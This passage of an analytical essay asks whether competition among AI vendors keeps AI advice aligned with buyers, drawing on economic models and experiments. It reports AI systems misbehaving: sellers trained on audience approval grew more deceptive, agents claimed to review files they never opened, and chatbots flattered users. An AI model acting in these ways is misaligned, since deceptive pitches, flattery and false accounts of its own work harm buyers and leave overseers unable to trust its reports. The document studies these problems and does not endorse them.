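| Verdict | Judge's score | Prosecutor's score | Defence lawyer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
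| Convict a guilty person | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Acquit a guilty person | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Convict an innocent person | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit an innocent person | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In every row, the two advisers' scores add up to the judge's, so the condition holds with no error.

Suppose 200 of 300 defendants are guilty. Each adviser starts by saying whatever would work best if the judge listened to nobody else. The prosecutor calls everyone guilty, which gives the judge no information. The defence lawyer calls all 100 innocent people innocent, along with 100 of the guilty ones. Half the people he calls innocent are therefore guilty, and the judge acquits them all because she acquits when the odds are even. Her average score is 1.67 instead of 2, although her two advisers' interests add up to her own.

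She does better once the advisers react to each other. The prosecutor scores 0 for each guilty person who goes free and 2 for each one she convicts, so he gains by telling her which 100 the lawyer lied about. The general proof works the same way. If the buyer is doing worse than she could, the vendors' weighted total is lower than it could be, so at least one vendor would gain by giving her the best advice. When no vendor can gain by changing its system, her advice must already be about as good as the best. If the weighted mix of the vendors' interests only approximates hers, she ends up at most 2*ε* worse off than with a perfectly aligned system.

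#### What the proof assumes about the buyer

The buyer in this theory is an ideal Bayesian, who revises her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence justifies. She knows how each vendor's system behaves, so she discounts the defence lawyer's claims by the right amount. Vendors can withhold information from her, but on average they can't make her overrate anything. The argument about capability concerns buyers who misjudge the information they have, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

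In one version, Collina and colleagues relax this a little by letting the user sometimes pick a worse option at random. The result still holds approximately under further conditions. But her mistakes differ from sway because they don't favour any vendor.

In another version, closer to how firms buy AI, the buyer evaluates all the systems, signs up with the one that serves her best, and uses only that. The guarantee then needs no assumptions about how much a system could teach her, but it does require her to measure correctly how well each system serves her. If buyers could do that, the argument about sway would fail at premise 4 anyway. The researchers call their analysis "highly stylized" and list better guarantees for less capable users as a direction for future work.

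#### Whether a mix like this exists

The researchers tested the condition by giving GPT-4.1 mini 100 rewordings of the same instruction and treating each version as a separate misaligned system. The versions rated films and judged ethical scenarios. Compared with the best single version, the best weighted mix cut the error against the target by about half for ethical judgements and by over 70% for films. A simple average did worse on films than the best single version, so the weights matter.

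They also calculated how many vendors would be enough if every vendor aimed at the user's interests and missed at random:

number of vendors > ln(2*AY*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

*A* is the number of actions, *Y* is the number of possible circumstances, and *δ* is the chance of failure that the user accepts. With 10 actions, 10 circumstances, a 5% chance of failure and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives 415 vendors. Fewer could be enough in practice, because 415 is a number that guarantees the result, not the minimum needed. But the paper lists only six AI providers as examples, and the calculation holds only if the vendors' errors are unrelated.

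### Interests that all vendors share

Competition cancels out conflicting interests, like those of the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, but not an interest that all the vendors share.

Suppose the oven maker is choosing between two Polish distributors, A and B, and consults two research tools. Each tool's vendor earns a commission worth 3 points from one of the distributors.

| Her choice | Worth to her | Worth to vendor 1 | Worth to vendor 2 | Vendors' average |
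|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor A | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Distributor B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |

The average is always 1.5 points above her own score, so the condition holds exactly. If vendor 2's tool recommends B, vendor 1 gains by showing her that A is better.

Now suppose the Polish market is really too small, and staying out would be worth 7 points to her. She will enter unless somebody tells her this. Each vendor also expects to earn 2 extra points if she enters, because a firm in a new market buys more reports. If she enters with distributor A, the vendors get 11 and 8 points, and if she stays out, they get 7 each. Neither vendor gains by warning her, so she enters and ends up with 6 points instead of 7.

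Vendors of AI products compete over which of them a buyer pays, so their interests in that choice cancel out. But they would all benefit if she came to believe that AI reports rarely need checking, or that a business like hers can't do without them. If competition limits how much vendors can sway her, it should limit claims that one product is better than another more than it limits claims that benefit the whole industry.

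### One model for everyone or one for each user

The court has only one judge, but real vendors serve many customers with different interests. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to this case in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* and find that the outcome depends on whether vendors can offer each user a different model.

They construct an example in which users get the information they need only if vendors can personalise their models. Suppose two users, Anna and Ben, need the same piece of information. Vendor 1 gains 1 point if Anna gets it and 2 points if Ben doesn't. Vendor 2's payoffs are the reverse. If each vendor has to offer both users the same model, it gets 1 point for a useful model and 2 for a useless one, so both vendors offer useless models and neither user learns anything. If vendors can personalise, vendor 1 informs Anna and vendor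 2 informs Ben.

In general, personalisation protects every user as long as each vendor's interests can be separated by user and, for each user, some mix of the vendors' interests matches that user's own. This protection survives when a new user with unusual preferences joins the market, whereas with a single model for everyone, a newcomer can remove others' protection. The researchers tested the condition using language models as vendors and demographic groups in an opinion survey as users. It held fairly well and improved as they added models, although some groups remained harder to match.

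This conflicts with the GPT-4o episode, where users recognised the flattery partly because they could compare answers from the same chatbot. With personalised models, a user who sees a strange answer online can't tell whether her own model would give it too. The theorem doesn't need such comparisons because it assumes that each user picks the best model for herself. If users can't do that, personalisation also makes it easier to flatter only those who respond to flattery, as the models that Williams and Carroll trained learned to do.

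### When exposing a rival doesn't pay

Economists have also studied why firms often leave their competitors' customers uninformed. The classic explanation comes from Gabaix and Laibson's 2006 paper, *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. They describe a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Hilton advertises it at $80 and makes up the $20 difference on extras, such as parking and phone calls, that guests don't think about when they book. An honest competitor charges $100 with free extras and warns travellers about Hilton's prices.

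A traveller who hears the warning knows to bring a mobile phone and take a taxi, which costs her $10 in inconvenience. Hilton is now a better deal for her than before, since she gets a $100 room for $90 in total. She stays there, Hilton loses money on her, and the honest hotel has paid for advertising that wins it no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". In their model, the hidden charges can survive even when there are many competitors and advertising is free.

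Printers are a real example. Over a printer's lifetime, ink cartridges cost about ten times as much as the printer itself, but only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a research tool costs €100 a month to provide. One vendor sells it for €80 and earns €20 in commissions by recommending certain distributors. A customer who follows the recommendations loses €50 a month. A competitor sells an honest tool for €100. The table shows the monthly cost to the customer, including losses and precautions.

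| Customer | Tool with commissions | Honest tool |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the commissions | €130, but she sees only €80 | €100 |
| Knows, and can protect herself for €10 | €90 | €100 |
| Knows, and can protect herself for €30 | €110 | €100 |

The competitor wins customers by exposing the commissions only if it would cost customers more to protect themselves than they save from the €20 discount that the commissions pay for. This helps the optimists, because a competitor then profits most from exposing the harms that buyers find hardest to avoid. But a customer who can't easily check a tool's recommendations probably can't check the competitor's accusation either. A dishonest vendor can accuse others as easily as an honest one, just as the maker of the least soothing stomach remedy in Nelson's example can call it the best.

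Exposing a rival can also damage the whole market. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a fund company that tells investors that picking stocks doesn't work. Its customers would then switch to index funds, which earn the industry much less. Similarly, a vendor that explains why AI forecasts of a new market are unreliable may persuade the oven maker to stop buying forecasts, including the vendor's own.

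Even the best vendor might prefer that customers not be able to judge quality directly. McGuire (1983) modelled doctors whose patients learn about quality only through experience and come to trust those who have treated them well. In this model there are too many incompetent doctors, and all doctors, including the most competent, may oppose efforts to inform patients about quality. An AI vendor with loyal customers may likewise oppose public tests, because customers who could easily compare products could more easily leave.

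#### Buyers who judge by anecdote

More competitors may not help if buyers learn the wrong lessons from experience. *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) presents three models of people who value worthless actions because they mistake what caused what. One, from "The Market for Quacks" (2006), concerns healers whose treatments are no better than doing nothing. Patients judge a healer by anecdote, so if a friend recovered after seeing him, they assume he cured her.

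Suppose every healer sells a useless treatment, half of all patients recover anyway, and a new patient asks one former patient of each healer. Her chance of hearing at least one success story is 50% with one healer, 75% with two, and 97% with five. Competition may lower the price, but it also makes her more likely to pay for a useless treatment.

Nora Szech extended this model to specialists who differ in quality. In one equilibrium of her version, the market's total benefit to society falls towards zero as the number of specialists grows, so having good specialists isn't enough if people choose by word of mouth.

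AI products do many things well, unlike quack medicine, but the comparison fits tasks that all the products do about equally badly, such as forecasting first-year sales in an unfamiliar country. If the oven maker tries five tools and one happens to forecast the right number, she may well subscribe to it and trust its next forecast.

### What AI sellers do when they compete

Experiments with AI sellers test these theories more directly, although most use simulated customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings.

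| Setting | Competitive gain | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | Sales up 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% |
| Elections | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3%, populist rhetoric up 12.5% |
| Social media | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6%, promotion of harmful behaviour up 16.3% |

The models became more deceptive even though they were instructed to be truthful. The changes are relative to how often the models misled people before, so if 10 in 100 sales pitches were deceptive, a 14% rise would bring that to about 11. On social media, the amount of disinformation nearly tripled.

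A simulated customer doesn't discover after buying the product that the pitch was false and ask for a refund. It also doesn't hear from a competitor who has investigated the pitch. The experiment therefore shows how competition for immediate approval affects a model, which is relevant to thumbs-up ratings, but it provides much less evidence about competition for renewals.

#### AI experts and human customers

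*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used real customers. Its experiments had the same basic setup as the one in which Dulleck and colleagues found that competition between human experts selling treatments did little without liability.

When language models played the experts, they earned substantially more than human experts, at the customers' expense. Customers were warier of them and approached them less often unless the expert was liable for solving the problem. The exception was AI experts that had data from earlier human markets and whose customers could verify the treatment they received. Those experts set more sensible prices and attracted more customers, but gave many of them the cheap treatment when they needed the expensive one.

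Competition worked much better when customers could see the AI's aims. In another version, human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose what it should pursue. The two most popular choices were the expert's own profit and the total gains of everyone in the market. When customers could see the choice, they went to experts whose AI pursued the total gains, and these experts strongly outcompeted both those with selfish AI and those who made their own decisions. These markets did better than markets with only human experts, even without liability, but the improvement disappeared when the choice was hidden.

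This is probably the best experimental evidence for the reply, because sellers won customers by being honest. But the researchers guaranteed that the disclosed aim was the real one. A vendor can advertise that its chatbot puts customers first when customers have no way to confirm it, and Erlei notes that disclosure may need some regulation to be credible. Each market also lasted only one round, so customers had no chance to catch a dishonest expert and switch.

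#### AI agents as customers

People may soon leave much of their shopping to AI agents, which could be harder to fool. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated the same kind of market with GPT-5.1 playing both sides. In markets that lasted 16 rounds, the sellers cut their prices until most customers bought, but they kept cheating unless they were instructed to care about others' earnings. Letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had only small and inconsistent effects on cheating.

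The AI customers mostly looked at how low the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers. An example with the experiment's numbers shows why this is a mistake. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both small and big ones. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and half of all problems are big.

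| Price of the cheap and expensive treatment | Seller's profit on each | What the seller does | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | Has no reason to cheat | 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 and −1 | Always gives the cheap one | 2 |

The second seller looks like the better deal, but its customers with big problems pay 3 and get nothing. A human customer could make the same mistake, and delegating the choice to an AI agent doesn't prevent it. GPT-5.1 was not a specialised shopping agent, though, and newer models or better instructions might improve the results. The simulation also gave customers no way to learn from one another.

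### What the leading companies compete over

Rivalry between AI companies is intense by one measure. Epoch AI combines more than fifty benchmarks into a single score, its Capabilities Index, and counts how often the top model changes. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The top model then changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. In some of those changes, a company overtook its own model. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts 12 changes between companies.

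The index measures how well models do on tests, so it shows competition over capability. A model could flatter its users more than its predecessor did and still take the lead. Companies also compete over honesty to some extent, as when Anthropic publicised how rarely Claude Opus 4.8 left flawed code unreported. But a place at the top of a ranking is much easier to advertise than a reduction in flattery, because customers may never have noticed they were being flattered.

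Fast turnover among leading models both helps and hurts buyers. A customer who catches a model misleading her can switch to one that is about as capable, so she loses little by leaving. But if the oven maker learns from her first year's sales that a report was wrong, about seven other models may have led the index since the tool wrote it. Her evidence is about a model she can probably no longer buy in the same form. She can still use it to judge the vendor, if the vendor trains its new models in a similar way.

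### Asking a second AI

A buyer can check one model's report with a second company's model, without waiting for a competitor to expose a mistake. This costs far less than a consultant. If there is a 20% chance that the report is badly wrong, a bad error would cost her €100,000, and the second model catches 40% of errors, one check saves her €8,000 on average. A month's subscription may cost €20. This is a strong point in favour of the reply, because cross-checking is worthwhile even when the second model isn't very good at it.

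How much she can conclude when the two models agree depends on whether their mistakes are related. Suppose each model gives a wrong figure on 20 questions out of 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4 questions, and they might give the same wrong figure on one of them. But both may rely on the same faulty source, such as a trade report that counts ovens in home kitchens. The table compares unrelated mistakes with a case in which the models get mostly the same questions wrong. The numbers are invented.

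| Out of 100 questions | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Both give the same wrong figure | 1 | 12 |
| The models disagree | 35 | 13 |
| Chance that an agreed figure is right | 98% | 86% |

When the models share mistakes, they also agree more often (87 times instead of 65). The pair that is worse at catching errors will therefore look more reliable to a buyer who doesn't know the right answers.

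This affects whether she hires the consultant, who charges €10,000 and is worth it if the chance of a bad error is above 10%. When the two models agree, the chance of an error is under 2% if their mistakes are unrelated, so she shouldn't hire him, but about 14% if they share mistakes, so she should. If she wrongly assumes the second opinion is independent, she could skip the check that would have caught the error.

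Several findings suggest that different companies' models share some weaknesses. All 11 models in Cheng's study sided with people asking for advice far more often than human advisers did, so asking a second chatbot about a quarrel is likely to produce the same reassurance. Smyth and colleagues tested agents running on several companies' models, and the agents often claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened. OpenAI's auditors found that every model they tested had seen some of the same coding problems in training. These findings concern shared habits and training material, but they don't measure how often two models give the same wrong figure, which is what the oven maker needs to know.

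The first model's report can also influence the second model, as Greenblatt found when he asked one AI to review another's work. Roy's experiment with pairs of Qwen models can't show how often this happens, because it didn't measure whether the listening model had accepted a mistake.

Collina and colleagues compare their theory to debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue over a claim and a human picks the winner. Its proponents hoped that honesty would win because lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, each participant heard only one persuader, with no opponent. A buyer who asks a second model for a critique gets something closer to a debate, provided that the second model looks for evidence itself and doesn't just comment on the first model's reasoning.

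She can reduce the influence of the first report by not showing it to the second model. If she asks only how many bakery ovens Poland buys in a year, thirty fluent pages can't influence the second model's answer, and her question doesn't reveal which answer she hopes for. She then has to compare the answers herself, which she can do for the two or three figures her decision depends on but is unlikely to do for the whole report.
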